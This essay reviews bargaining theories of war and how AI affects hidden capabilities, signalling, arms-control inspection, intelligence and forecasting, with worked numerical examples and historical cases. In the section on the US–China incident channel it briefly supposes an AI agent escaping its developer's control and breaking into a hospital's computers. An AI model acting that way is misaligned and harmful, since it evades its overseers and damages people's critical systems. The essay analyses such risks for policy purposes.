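More generally, if the two sides split the saving from peace equally, a state does better to keep the system secret when the rival's countermeasures would reduce the state's chance of winning by more than the war would cost it. A state that could claim the whole saving would reveal the system as long as p′ stayed above 0.5, while a state that got none of it would never gain by revealing. Secrecy would become more attractive if AI lowered the costs of war. With an equal split and a cost of 0.05 on each side, for instance, fighting with the secret intact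 is worth 0.65, so the state gains by revealing only if p′ stays above 0.65.

Lindsey's full model also covers states with nothing impressive to hide. B can attack A using a plan that A knows about or a second plan whose quality only B knows, and A has to choose which one to guard against. A first makes an offer. B can accept it, fight, or prove what it has and settle on the terms just described. In the example below, the second plan could be an attack by autonomous vehicles across ground that A thinks impassable. The figures are B's chances of winning:

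| B's second plan | Known plan: A guards against it / against the other | Second plan: A guards against it / against the other | B's share if it reveals the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better than the known plan | 0.4 / 0.6 | 0.6 / 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Equally good | 0.4 / 0.6 | 0.4 / 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Worse | 0.4 / 0.6 | 0.27 / 0.4 | 0.4 |

Suppose war costs each side 0.06, and A assigns probabilities of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 to B's second plan being better than, as good as or worse than the known plan. In equilibrium, A makes no serious offer and guards against the known plan with probability 0.7. If B's second plan is better, B fights, because war is worth 0.75 to it and revealing the plan only 0.6. If the two plans are equally good, B reveals this and settles. If the second plan is worse, B reveals this three times out of four and otherwise attacks using the known plan, hoping that A is guarding against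 a threat that doesn't exist. The risk of war is 25 per cent, and more than half of it comes from the case where B's second plan is worse.

Willingness to fight is therefore poor evidence of strength, as in Slantchev and Tarar's argument about bluffing. Lindsey also finds that the risk of war approaches zero when surprise is worth either very little or a great deal. In the first case, B gains little by keeping its secret, and in the second, A makes a generous offer to avoid being surprised.

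His main example of a strong state hiding its plan is the Gulf War of 1991. American planners expected about 10,000 dead and wounded from a direct assault on Iraqi forces in Kuwait, and Iraqi commanders thought that losses of several thousand would make Washington negotiate. The Americans planned to go around the Iraqi army through the western desert, with expected casualties of 3,000 to 5,000. The plan depended partly on satellite navigation and partly on Iraq keeping its best troops in Kuwait. Most of the receivers the Americans used were commercial models, so Iraq could have checked an American warning by buying one and driving a few vehicles into the desert, but the warning would have ruined the plan.

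The case shows why the United States kept quiet, but it does not show that Iraq would have left Kuwait if it had known. It also suggests that a state may not foresee how a rival will use a technology in war, even when that technology is on sale. Iraq's commanders overlooked what satellite navigation made possible in the desert. In the same way, a general staff could download a rival's AI model without guessing what the rival planned to do with it.

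Lindsey gives Britain in 1756 as an example of a state that overestimated its enemy. British leaders wrongly believed that France could invade across the Channel, and France kept up its apparent preparations to encourage this belief. Britain concentrated its forces at home and left Minorca poorly defended, so France attacked Minorca. The mistake put Britain in a bad defensive position that made war more attractive to France, rather than leading Britain to make concessions.

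The United States and China tend to assume the worst about each other's AI. This is reassuring in one respect, because a state that overrates its rival will usually concede more. But it may also defend against the wrong threat. A government preoccupied with autonomous cyberattacks, for example, might neglect its defences against ordinary missiles.

### When a secret capability is worth revealing

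Some weapons may stop working altogether once the enemy learns about them. Green and Long (2017), in *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, call these clandestine capabilities. In the 1960s, for example, the United States became very good at tracking Soviet missile submarines. It kept this secret for fear that the Soviet Union would make its submarines quieter. A spy ring eventually gave the secret away, the Soviet Union responded as feared, and the United States needed years to recover part of the capability.

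Before a government reveals a secret capability, Green and Long advise it to consider whether it has a substitute for that capability and how easily the rival could respond. Their example of a secret to keep is CANOPY WING, an American programme of the 1980s known from East German intelligence sources. It allegedly aimed to disrupt Soviet command systems, including those for nuclear forces, by exploiting weaknesses that the Soviet Union could have fixed fairly easily.

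By contrast, the United States risked little in 1983 when it published intercepted Soviet air-defence communications, which exposed Soviet lies about the shooting down of a Korean airliner. It had other ways to listen, and the Soviet air-defence forces were likely to resist an expensive change to their procedures.

The argument about crises and wars applies only partly to peacetime. In *Conceal or Reveal?*, Green and Long (2020) find that in a long peacetime competition, states are more likely to signal a secret capability if they could duplicate it and doubt that their rival can counter it. The political gain can be considerable. Holmes (2020) points out in *Article Review 145*, a review of their article, that a state that displays its strength may attract allies and discourage its rival's allies.

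None of this work is specifically about AI, but its two conditions apply fairly directly. A state that has used AI to find a flaw in a rival's air-defence software should keep it secret, because the rival could remove the flaw with one update. A state whose factory produces tens of thousands of cheap drones can show them without losing much of their military value, because the rival may need years to build enough defences. Target-recognition software falls in between, because the rival could disguise its vehicles but the owner could retrain the software on the disguises.

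Progress in AI could change both conditions. If AI finds new software flaws quickly, losing one matters less, so a government can reveal it more freely. If AI also helps the rival repair its software quickly, the government has more reason to conceal every flaw it knows about. It isn't clear which effect would be larger. A rival might also copy what it sees, a danger that Allison, Herzog and colleagues discuss in *Correspondence* (2020). Copying may be a greater danger with AI than with submarines, since two states that start from similar models may differ mainly in knowing which uses are worth pursuing.

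Secrecy also causes problems inside the state that practises it. Green and Long report that even in classified war games, many participants may know nothing about a secret system except that they should assume it works. One American war-gamer called such systems "magic pixie dust". Holmes adds that forces tend to use a weapon badly if they have never practised with it under realistic conditions. A government that hides an AI system too thoroughly may therefore leave itself, as well as its rival, less certain of what the system can do.

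### Exaggeration and selective display

A government can reveal what a weapon can do without revealing how it works. In the 1980s, according to Green and Long, the United States apparently let the Soviet Union learn that its stealth aircraft were effective while feeding it false information about how they worked. In a 1988 assessment, the CIA found no evidence of a Soviet system to counter the aircraft. With AI, a government could show what a drone swarm can do while hiding the sensors, training data and rules that make it work.

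A display can also mislead a rival about strength. Holmes recalls the strategist Edward Luttwak's comparison of Soviet and American warships. Soviet designers put missiles, guns and antennas on deck, which made the ships look formidable. American designers later put missiles in silos inside the hull, which was better technology but looked less impressive. AI is even less visible than a missile silo, so a state that wants to impress others has reason to display the machines that carry it, whether or not their software is good.

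A state may exaggerate for reasons other than a better bargain. In *Selective Disclosure*, Mahnken considers how disclosures can lead competitors to spend money defending against a capability they only partly understand. Companies also have reason to exaggerate, since it attracts investors. Karl Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, advises a country that leads in AI not to oversell its military potential, because a fearful rival might attack before the lead grows. He notes that the American government has less influence over such impressions than the companies do. The exaggerated claims a rival hears may therefore come from companies rather than from a government trying to bluff.

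### What would convince a rival

A demonstration does not have to be conclusive to prevent a war. In the drone example, S makes the generous offer if it puts the probability that D's drones work above two-thirds. Suppose that working drones always pass a public demonstration, but that D can sometimes stage a success with faulty ones. The table shows how unlikely a staged success must be for a pass to change S's offer:

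| S's belief, before the demonstration, that the drones work | A pass secures the generous offer if faulty drones would pass less often than |
|---|---|
| 0.6 | 3 times in 4 |
| 0.4 | 1 time in 3 |
| 0.2 | 1 time in 8 |

A demonstration that is easy to fake is enough if S is already fairly inclined to believe that the drones work, but D needs one that is hard to fake if S is sceptical. If the demonstration fails, S knows that the drones are faulty and makes the low offer, which D accepts. There is no war in either case.

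But in this model D has no reason to hold the demonstration if its drones work. S always offers the least that D will accept, so D ends up with 0.6 whether it fights or settles. If the demonstration would reduce D's military advantage even slightly, D would refuse to hold it. D will accept such a loss only if it expects some share of the gains from peace.

A military exercise shows that a force can operate certain machines together, but its organizers choose the targets, the weather and the jamming, and they can also stage the software's role. From a distance, drones following preprogrammed routes or flown by hidden pilots may look much like drones making their own decisions. A parade is even easier to stage, since the machines only have to move past the spectators.

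The rival could ask to choose the test conditions. This would make the demonstration much harder to fake, and the rival would learn more about how the system performs against an enemy that adapts. But it would also learn where the system fails. Handing over the software for the rival to test would be worse. Unlike an inspector who counts tanks, the rival would then have a copy of what it was inspecting, and could keep looking for weaknesses after the talks ended.

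Published evaluations of AI models are harder to stage than demonstrations, because foreign engineers can repeat many of the tests when a model is publicly available. A state would therefore find it hard to bluff about such a model, but could more easily bluff about what its army has built with the model.

Combat gives the most convincing evidence of an AI system's capabilities, because the enemy is trying to make the system fail. But using the system in combat may also exhaust the advantage it provides.

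### A parade and a secret attack

On 3 September 2025, China held a large military parade in Beijing to mark 80 years since the end of the Second World War. It displayed uncrewed combat aircraft, some intended to fly with piloted fighters, as well as large underwater drones and armed ground robots. Chinese officials said that all the equipment was in active service. Foreign analysts could measure the machines and infer something about their range and payload, but could learn almost nothing about how well the machines would find a target or cope with jamming.

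Three months earlier, on 1 June, Ukraine had attacked several Russian air bases in Operation Spiderweb. Its security service had smuggled small drones into Russia and hidden them under the roofs of wooden cabins carried on lorries. The roofs opened by remote control near the bases, one of them in Siberia more than 4,000 kilometres from Ukraine. By Ukraine's account, the operation took more than 18 months to prepare and used 117 drones, which hit 41 aircraft. American officials estimated that the drones hit about 20 aircraft and destroyed about 10 of them.

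In terms of the earlier example, p′ was very low for this plan, because Russia could have searched the lorries and moved the bombers if it had learned of it even a day in advance. Ukraine therefore had good reason to keep the plan secret, even though the two sides were due to negotiate in Istanbul the day after the attack. Once the attack had taken place, Ukraine could use the result as evidence of what its forces could do, but Russia could start guarding against a repetition.

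AI seems to have played a modest part. Human pilots controlled the drones remotely, and Ukraine's security service said AI helped some drones continue along a planned route when they lost the signal. The location of the lorries was a much more important secret than the software.

The contrast fits Green and Long's distinction between peacetime competition and war. China wanted to impress other governments over the long term, and seeing a fleet of unmanned machines would not make it easy for rivals to counter. But the parade was also a patriotic ceremony that may have been aimed largely at the Chinese public, so it is weak evidence for any theory of signalling. States may also reveal new weapons in a crisis. *Competition in the Shadow of Technology*, a study by the Washington research institute CSIS, suggests that a state might do so instead of taking military action or to make brinkmanship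 less risky.

### Why inspection is difficult

Inspectors could provide proof that a parade cannot, but they may see more than the host wants. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) argues that this problem is the main obstacle to arms control. An agreement must make a state's weapons programme visible enough to show compliance, but the state will not be secure if inspectors also learn how to attack its bases or where its other forces are weak.

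A simplified form of their condition for an agreement illustrates the first requirement. Suppose a secret attempt to arm has a 20 per cent chance of success in each period. Success would give the cheating state 4 units more than it would get if the agreement collapsed, and the agreement is worth 1 unit to it. Cheating therefore gains it 0.8 units on average. The state loses the agreement if the attempt succeeds, because the rival then sees the new weapons, or if the rival detects the attempt before that. Cheating is not worthwhile if the chance of early detection is at least 75 per cent.

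Satellites and spies may be enough to reach that level without inspectors. If they offer only a 30 per cent chance of detection, inspections must make up the difference. But if inspections that raised the chance above 60 per cent would also reveal enough to make attacking the host attractive, no level of inspection would satisfy both sides.

Coe and Vaynman find this trade-off in three periods of arms competition that account for almost 40 per cent of the world's arming over the past two centuries. They argue that Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections after 1991 because it thought the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein, not because it had weapons to hide. The resulting uncertainty contributed to the 2003 war. Between the world wars, the great powers were most successful at limiting large warships, which they could count through espionage. During the Cold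 War, most agreements covered weapons that each superpower could monitor from outside.

AI looks like a hard case for arms control. In their essay in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Volpe place it in a "dead zone" because its civilian and military uses are so hard to tell apart. The essay draws on their *Dual Use Deception* (2023), which covers technologies with both kinds of use. Nuclear inspectors can visit a power station and learn little about the host's conventional forces, but someone checking an AI model might need to see its algorithms, its training data and details of how the armed forces use it.

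One proposal is for leading states and companies to form an "AI cartel" that keeps military systems recognisably different from civilian ones, for example by running them on distinct hardware or isolated networks. The proposal cites the history of rockets as a precedent. Long-range missiles and space launchers were at first deployed in similar ways in the 1960s, but governments later put missiles in hardened underground silos and kept launchers above ground, which made them easy to tell apart.

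This proposal might make it easier to count military AI systems, but would do less to show how good they are. It also requires rivals to give up a chance to deceive that some of them may value. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) warns that advances in monitoring, including AI and small satellites, don't necessarily help either, because the information that verifies an agreement can also give the observer a military advantage.

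### Signals of intention and the US–China channel

Some signals are meant to show how a government intends to use AI, regardless of how capable its AI is. *Decoding Intentions*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, treats costly signals as a tool for reducing the risk of unintended escalation. It acknowledges that such signals can confuse some audiences and that transparency may conflict with privacy and security. These signals also provide limited evidence about capabilities. Heavy spending on testing facilities, for example, shows that a government takes reliability seriously, but a rival still doesn't know whether the systems passed the tests.

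In September 2026 the United States and China announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The American and Chinese statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) each describe the channel in one sentence and do not define an incident. In November the two governments were still developing the channel. According to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that month that it would let either side promptly warn the other about serious incidents. He also expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release.

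A hotline between two governments could be useful if an AI agent escaped its developer's control in one country and broke into a hospital's computers in the other. An early call might keep the victim's government from treating the break-in as a deliberate attack. The call alone would not prove much, because a government that had ordered the attack could also claim it was an accident. The claim would be more convincing if the caller supplied technical records or helped to stop the agent.

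Warning another country about an AI incident could also reveal a capability. A government that reports that one of its country's AI agents has broken into a well-protected network admits that the country's models can do so, and that their developer lost control of them. The US and Chinese governments therefore have some reason to report incidents late or vaguely. The technology analyst Paul Triolo told VOA, in *US, China plan AI incident channel*, that each country would first need rules requiring its own companies to report serious incidents, and that the two countries would then need to agree on a threshold for notifying each other. He thought the channel's durability would depend on how well it protected sensitive information.

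The announcement does not require either side to disclose what its military AI can do, and neither would be likely to use an accident hotline for that. The exchange on testing might do more to improve estimates of strength. If American and Chinese engineers agreed on what makes a good test, they would at least have fewer reasons to interpret the same published result differently.

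## Does AI-enabled intelligence narrow or widen uncertainty?

A state can use AI to learn more about its rival than the rival discloses, for instance by searching satellite images for new launch sites, sorting intercepted messages, or reading procurement notices like those that showed which models the Chinese military wanted to run. Whether this makes war less likely depends on who learns what. A state may learn more about its rival, learn more about its own forces and aims, or learn that its rival can now see what it is doing, and these kinds of knowledge can have opposite effects.

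### The evidence from satellites

Faster analysis should help a state understand its rival's forces. Satellites and radio receivers collect more data than analysts can examine, so software that flags a new vehicle park or an unusual pattern of messages could help them notice changes sooner.

Reconnaissance satellites brought an earlier improvement in intelligence. In *Cold War in Space*, Muszyński-Sulima (2023) argues that they gave the United States and the Soviet Union unprecedented amounts of information about each other and ended the intelligence shortage of the early Cold War.

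The political scientists Bryan Early and Erik Gartzke tested whether reconnaissance satellites prevent attacks. They describe the study in an article for the Lowy Institute. They combined new data on which countries had these satellites with records of militarised disputes between states from 1950 to 2010. Countries with satellites were significantly less likely to be attacked in a major dispute, after accounting for power, distance, alliances and ongoing rivalries. The article does not include the size of the effect. In Good Authority, they write that commercial imagery was widely available only from about 2000, but that a limited test suggested it also reduces the risk of attack.

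Few countries had their own satellites for most of this period, and those that did may have differed from the rest in ways the controls missed. The result is also stronger evidence about surprise attacks than about intelligence in general. Early and Gartzke argue that satellites deter an attacker because it knows that others are watching and that it can do little to stop them. Unlike a spy, who is useless once exposed, a satellite still works when everyone knows it is there.

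Suppose D and S each hold half of a territory. D would win a war for the whole with probability 0.7 if it took S by surprise, but only 0.5 if S saw the attack coming. If fighting loses each side 0.1 of the territory's total value, a surprise attack is worth 0.6 to D and an expected one 0.4, while peace is worth 0.5. D will attack unless it thinks S has at least an even chance of detecting its preparations. If S has a perfect detection system that D doesn't know about, D attacks anyway, and each side ends up with 0.4 instead of 0.5. The system improves S's defence, but it would prevent the war only if D knew about it.

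AI is only partly like satellites in this respect. A general knows that satellites pass overhead but not how well software can analyze their images, so he may attack in the mistaken belief that his preparations went unnoticed. The software's owner could warn him, but the warning might help him evade the software. AI tools that break into a rival's computers are even less like satellites, because the rival can fix the vulnerability once it discovers the intrusion.

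Satellites also show what a rival is doing better than they show why. Early and Gartzke recall in 360info that satellites revealed Russia's military build-up before its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, but many observers suspected that Vladimir Putin was bluffing. He invaded despite losing the advantage of strategic surprise. One failure does not refute a statistical tendency, but AI that only made the images quicker to read would not have established what Putin intended.

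A state that depends on a commercial satellite company for images could also lose much of its view of a rival during a crisis. According to Lawfare, Planet Labs, one such company, has reportedly restricted images of conflict zones at the US government's request.

### Deception and conflicting forecasts

*Prediction and Judgment* (Goldfarb and Lindsay, 2022) treats AI as a cheaper way to make statistical predictions. Cheaper prediction makes good data and clear human judgement more valuable, and Lindsay finds both scarce in war. In a passage quoted by OODA Loop, the paper calls the overall effect on decision-making "indeterminate", because making more predictions does not necessarily improve an organisation's performance.

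They also expect data and judgement to become targets, according to the abstract reproduced in Mind Matters' *Study* (2022). A rival could set out decoy vehicles to mislead image-recognition software, or plant misleading examples in the data from which a system learns (*data poisoning*). It could also publish false procurement notices for foreign software to find, or use AI to fake photographs and recordings.

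Better surveillance also gives states more reason to deceive. *Learning When to Fight* (Gibilisco, Hirsch and Minowa, 2026) cites a 2008 model by Adam Meirowitz and Anne Sartori in which states that arm in secret deliberately leave their strength ambiguous. Two great powers might therefore improve both their surveillance and their deception without learning much more about each other. But a great power might learn more about a small state that lacks the resources for such deception.

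Karadeniz (2025), reviewing Edward Geist's book *Deterrence under Uncertainty*, describes a more ambitious form of deception. Geist, a researcher at the think tank RAND, thinks the limits on reasoning under uncertainty make total awareness of an enemy unattainable. He suggests that states could build "fog-of-war machines" that would combine AI-generated fakes, false signals and radar deception.

According to Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, Geist argues that AI may improve deception enough for nuclear deterrence to hold. An attacker that could not be sure of finding every missile would have to expect retaliation. Fearon also cited decoys as a reason to doubt that AI would make a first strike reliable.

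However, the argument holds only if the attacker knows that it might be deceived. Suppose a state has 50 missiles and 50 convincing decoys, and its rival's software identifies 50 targets. A rival that knows about the decoys has reason to hold back, but one that does not may believe that it has found the whole force and that a first strike would succeed, which makes the deception more dangerous.

Even without deliberate deception, two governments may get conflicting forecasts. Suppose each general staff puts its own chance of winning at 0.55. If war costs each side 0.1, a deal is possible, because the estimates sum to 1.1, less than the limit of 1.2. Each government then adopts a forecasting system trained on its own exercises and intelligence, and each system raises its owner's estimate to 0.65. The estimates now sum to 1.3, so no deal is possible. If neither forecast comes with an explanation,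 the two governments will struggle to work out why they disagree, and each may trust its own system more than the other's. They could run the same published model on the same public evidence, but each would still want to add its secrets.

### When a better forecast makes war more likely

Even an honest and fairly accurate forecast of a rival's strength can lead to war. In the drone example, S makes the generous offer, which D accepts even if its drones work, only when S believes there is more than a two-thirds chance that they work. Suppose S now has an AI system that reports whether the drones work and is right 80 per cent of the time, both when they work and when they don't.

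If S initially believes with probability 0.6 that the drones work, then without the system it makes the low offer, and the risk of war is 60 per cent. With the system, a report that the drones work raises S's belief to 0.86, so it makes the generous offer. War then occurs only if the drones work and the system wrongly reports that they do not, which has a probability of 12 per cent.

If S initially believes there is a 0.8 probability that the drones work, it would make the generous offer without the system and there would be no war. But a report that the drones do not work lowers that probability to 0.5, so S makes the low offer, and D fights if the report is wrong. The system therefore raises the risk of war from zero to 16 per cent.

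| Accuracy of the system | Risk of war if S's initial belief is 0.6 | Risk of war if S's initial belief is 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| No system | 60% | 0% |
| 60% | 24% | 0% |
| 70% | 18% | 24% |
| 80% | 12% | 16% |
| 90% | 6% | 8% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% |

When S's initial belief is 0.8, a system that is right 60 per cent of the time is too unreliable to change S's offer. A system that is right 70 per cent of the time is reliable enough for S to act on, but it still makes many mistakes, which create a risk of war. Further gains in accuracy reduce that risk, but only a perfect system eliminates it.

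The risk of war is greater if S trusts the system too much. Suppose D has used decoys to reduce the system's accuracy to 60 per cent, but S still thinks it is 90 per cent. S then makes the low offer whenever the system reports that the drones do not work. If S's initial belief that the drones work is 0.8, the risk of war is 32 per cent. If S knew the true accuracy, it would ignore the report and there would be no war.

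### Learning about one's own strength

AI can also help a state learn about itself, for example by simulating battles or analysing its exercises. Gibilisco, Hirsch and Minowa model a state, B, that does not know its own strength but can spend resources to learn it before its rival, A, makes a single offer. A cannot see whether B has done so or what B has learned.

Suppose B's chance of winning could be anything from 0.35 to 0.65, with every value equally likely, and war costs each side 0.1. If B learns nothing, it expects 0.4 from war, so A offers exactly 0.4 and B accepts. But this offer leaves B indifferent between accepting and fighting, which is when information is most useful to it. If B discovered that it was stronger than average, it would do better to fight. With an offer of 0.4, learning is worth 0.0375 to B, so it will not reliably stay ignorant if learning costs less than that.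 The paper's formulas give the following results:

| Cost of learning to B | Probability that B learns its strength | A's offer | Risk of war |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.010 | 100% | 0.45 | 33% |
| 0.025 | 93% | 0.43 | 38% |
| 0.035 | 87% | 0.41 | 42% |
| 0.040 | 0% | 0.40 | 0% |

If a new simulation tool reduced the cost of learning from 0.04 to 0.035, the risk of war would jump from zero to 42 per cent. Further reductions would lower the risk, but not below 33 per cent. When the cost is very low, A offers more because it expects B to know its strength. As the cost rises towards 0.035, B learns less often, which reduces the risk, but A also offers less, which increases the risk by more.

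In the first three rows, therefore, B is less likely to have private information when the risk of war is higher, which reverses the usual relationship between private information and war. A researcher who compared only such cases might conclude that private information promotes peace. Gibilisco and colleagues warn that when states choose whether to learn, such correlations are hard to interpret as evidence for or against bargaining models.

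Learning can also prevent a war directly. Suppose B's chance of winning could be anything from 0.2 to 0.8. If A thinks B knows its own strength, A's best offer is only 0.3, because B's response is so hard to predict that a better offer would make peace only a little more likely. If B does know its strength, it accepts 0.3 one time in three, when it has learned that it is weak. If B does not know, it expects 0.4 from war and always refuses. A may therefore start a war by accident if it wrongly assumes that B knows its strength.

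Greater initial uncertainty could therefore lead to more peace, because it gives B more reason to learn. In the model, this can happen only if the uncertainty is large, the cost of learning is moderate and B is uncertain mainly about its own costs of war. If B is uncertain only about its chance of winning, greater uncertainty never reduces the risk of war. AI seems to add mainly to uncertainty about capabilities, so the model gives little reason to expect that uncertainty to make peace more likely.

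A government might reduce the danger by letting its rival know that it has studied its own strength. Gibilisco and colleagues suggest that it could publicise its exercises while keeping the results secret. The rival would then know whether the government had studied its own strength, but not how strong it was.

### Learning what victory is worth

*Informational Effects in Conflict Escalation* (Sorokin and Winter, September 2026) reaches a more hopeful conclusion about self-knowledge. It studies a confrontation in which two parties make no offers and each decides only how far to escalate before conceding. The longer the confrontation lasts, the greater the risk of a disaster that neither party controls. The party that concedes gets a payoff of 1, and the other gets 1 plus the benefit of prevailing. If disaster comes first, both get nothing.

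Before the confrontation, each party privately estimates its own benefit from prevailing. The two benefits are independent, so neither party can use its own estimate to predict the other's. The parties start in symmetrical positions, with estimates drawn from the same distribution.

The main result is that if both parties' estimates become more accurate without becoming higher on average, peace becomes more likely and both parties are better off on average. A party that learns it has little to gain concedes sooner, while one that learns it has a lot to gain holds out longer. The earlier concessions matter more because the confrontation ends as soon as either party concedes.

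The probability of avoiding disaster can be much higher when each party knows its own benefit. Suppose each party's benefit is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. The probability is 0.8 if neither party knows more than this and 0.873 if each knows its own benefit exactly. For benefits between 0 and 10, it rises from 0.286 to 0.533.

In this model, tools that only make disaster less likely at each stage of escalation do not make peace more likely, because the parties respond by escalating further. Sorokin and Winter apply this to hotlines and better early warning, although they accept that such measures may help in other ways. An AI system that reduced false alarms might therefore encourage both governments to take more risks. According to the model, a confrontation would be safer if the system instead helped each government work out how much it valued a disputed strait.

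The contrast with Gibilisco and colleagues' result depends on whether one side can buy off the other, as well as on whether the model concerns strength or stakes. In their bargaining model, B can also cause a war by learning its own costs, while ignorance is safe because A can make an offer that an ignorant B will accept. In Sorokin and Winter's model, neither party can buy the other off, so disaster is possible even when both are ignorant. Better self-knowledge is therefore more likely to help once a confrontation has become a test of endurance than while a state can still settle it with an acceptable offer.

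Sorokin and Winter make no claim about information that affects the value of winning for both sides, and their model does not cover uncertainty about who would win a war. They also find that, starting from symmetry, a small improvement in one party's information helps half as much as the same improvement for both. But if one party already knows much more than the other, informing the less informed party can make disaster more likely.

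In their example, each party's benefit is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. One party knows its benefit exactly, while the other has such poor information that its estimate is almost always close to 0.5. The less informed party usually concedes almost immediately, so the probability of peace is above 0.9999. If both parties knew their own benefits exactly, the probability would fall to 0.873. A government that adopted AI analysis to catch up with a better-informed rival could therefore make a confrontation more dangerous, even if the analysis was accurate.

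## Statistical studies of hidden capabilities and the outbreak of war

Researchers cannot directly observe the military strength that states hide, so statistical studies use proxies that can be recorded for many pairs of states and should vary with the amount of private information. Early and Gartzke used reconnaissance satellite ownership. Other scholars have used secret treaties, the balance of power and published estimates of military strength.

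Any proxy for private information may affect war for other reasons, so the results are only as reliable as the link between the proxy and that information. Gartzke is more pessimistic, arguing in *War Is in the Error Term* that if uncertainty causes wars, their outbreak must look partly random to any observer.

### Secret allies

*Mutual Optimism as a Cause of Conflict* (2016), by the political scientists Muhammet Bas and Robert Schub, comes closest to a direct test of whether hidden capabilities lead to war (summarised in Chicago Policy Review's *Causes of War*). Bas and Schub study alliances that the members kept secret. These are a good proxy for hidden capabilities because historians often know about them now, although the rival presumably did not at the time.

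Suppose states A and B each have 10 units of strength, and a state's chance of winning is its side's share of the combined strength. A has a secret ally with 5 units. A expects to fight with 15 units against 10, so it estimates its chance of winning at 0.6. B sees 10 units on each side and estimates its own chance at 0.5. The estimates sum to 1.1, although neither state has reasoned badly. A could correct B's estimate by publishing the alliance treaty, but B might then look for an ally too.

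A careful B would consider that A might have an ally it cannot see. In Bas and Schub's study, each state makes an allowance for this. The table shows the sum of the two estimates in the example, assuming that a secret ally always has 5 units and that the allowance is 2 units:

| Who has a secret ally | Sum with no allowance | Sum if each state adds 2 units to its rival |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1.00 | 0.91 |
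| A only | 1.10 | 1.01 |
| Both | 1.20 | 1.11 |

Allowing for the possibility that a rival has secret allies reduces mutual optimism but does not remove it, because a state that has a secret ally is stronger than its rival assumes. Two states without secret allies become slightly too pessimistic, so their estimated chances of winning can sum to less than one.

Bas and Schub take their treaty data from the Alliance Treaty Obligations and Provisions data set, which records whether an alliance's provisions were secret. They measure strength with the Composite Index of National Capabilities, which averages a country's shares of the world's population, urban population, iron and steel production, energy consumption, soldiers and military spending. For two countries, A and B, A adds its own strength to that of its public and secret allies, leaving out any that are also allied with B. It compares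 this total with the combined strength of B and B's public allies, plus an allowance for B's hidden allies. B makes the same calculation from its own point of view.

They then look at whether the two states began a militarised dispute, which includes threats and displays of force as well as fighting. They count only the states that were in the dispute from the start, because counting a state that joined later to honour its treaty would make alliances look like a cause of the conflict. They also account for the two states' relative power, distance, types of government and existing alliances.

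With these factors held constant, the chance of a dispute was 2.7 per cent without mutual optimism and 4.3 per cent with it. If these were constant yearly chances, about 24 per cent of pairs without mutual optimism and 36 per cent of pairs with it would have at least one dispute in ten years. Bas and Schub also estimate that the chance of a dispute rises only from 2.6 to 3.1 per cent as the degree of optimism, measured by the sum of the two estimates, rises from 0.8 to 1.3.

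The bargaining model could explain the difference between these results. Moderate optimism still leaves room for a settlement in the model, so one would expect a weak relationship over most of the range. But the difference could also mean that having a secret pact matters more than how much strength the pact adds. That would be a problem for the theory, because it would suggest that something else about states with secret pacts makes them likely to fight.

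### Why states sign secret pacts

States often look for allies because they expect a war. In April 1866, for example, Prussia and Italy secretly agreed that Italy would join a war against Austria if Prussia started one within three months. The war began in June. The pact helped prepare for the war, so the war's outbreak after the pact does not show that Austria's ignorance made any difference. Controls for distance and relative power cannot solve this problem, because they do not measure whether a government was already planning to fight.

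Leaked pacts could help separate the two explanations. If hidden strength causes disputes, the risk of a dispute should fall once the rival learns about the pact. If the pact merely reflects a plan for war, the risk should stay high, at least until the leak spoils the plan. This comparison would be imperfect, because a government might leak a pact deliberately to deter an attack.

The way historians learned about the pacts may also bias the estimate. The Bolsheviks published many of tsarist Russia's secret agreements after taking power in 1917, and defeat in the First World War led to the opening of archives in Berlin and Vienna. If pacts are more likely to come to light when their members fight and lose, pacts that came before a conflict make up a disproportionate share of the list, and the estimated effect is too large.

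Pacts that never came to light lower the estimate instead, because they leave some mutually optimistic pairs in the group classed as having no mutual optimism. Chicago Policy Review suggests for this reason that the true effect may be larger. Pacts that a rival's spies had discovered would also lower the estimate, since the rival was not mistaken. It isn't clear which of these errors is largest.

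Most known secret alliances date from the decades before the end of the First World War, so the evidence applies mainly to the diplomacy of that period. It also concerns disputes, most of which never become wars. Mutual optimism might make a state more willing to threaten its rival without making it more willing to fight once the rival stands firm.

Bas and Schub's historical example is a crisis that stopped short of war. In 1908 Austria-Hungary annexed Bosnia and Herzegovina, which it had occupied for thirty years. Serbia objected and counted on Russian support. According to Bas and Schub, a secret alliance between Germany and Austria-Hungary gave Serbia and Austria-Hungary different expectations about whether Germany would become involved, which made the crisis worse. Russia and then Serbia gave way in March 1909, after Germany made clear that it supported Austria-Hungary.

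The 1914 case fits the theory only in part. Germany and Austria-Hungary published their 1879 alliance treaty in 1888, so Germany's support cannot have come as a complete surprise. Serbia and Russia could not be sure how far Germany would go for an ally that had started the crisis itself, but that uncertainty was partly about Germany's resolve. A secret ally is therefore a less pure example of hidden capability than it appears from the numbers, because its strength counts only if it decides to fight.

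*Domestic uncertainty, third-party resolve, and international conflict* (2018) studies long-standing rivals between 1920 and 2001 and finds that conflict between them becomes more likely when domestic politics change in a country allied with one of them. It argues that such a change leads the rivals to form inconsistent estimates of their relative capabilities and resolve. This can happen even when the alliance is public, because neither rival knows what the ally's new leaders will do. Here too, uncertainty is hard to separate from other causes, since a new government's policies might provoke conflict even if no one is uncertain about them.

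### When uncertainty goes with peace

In *How Uncertainty about War Outcomes Affects War Onset*, Bas and Schub (2016) report that uncertainty makes conflict less likely. They measure how hard the outcome would be for anyone to predict, given that other states might join the war. This differs from the uncertainty in their work on secret alliances, where a secret ally makes two states disagree about who would win, which is why the two findings seem to contradict each other.

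In a simplified example, four states have a combined strength of 50 units, and one attacks another. If the attacker has 30 units, its victim 10 and the two others 5 each, the attacker's side will have between 0.6 and 0.8 of the total, whichever sides the others take. If all four states have 12.5 units, that share could be anything from 0.25 to 0.75, so the attacker has much more reason to worry about what the others will do.

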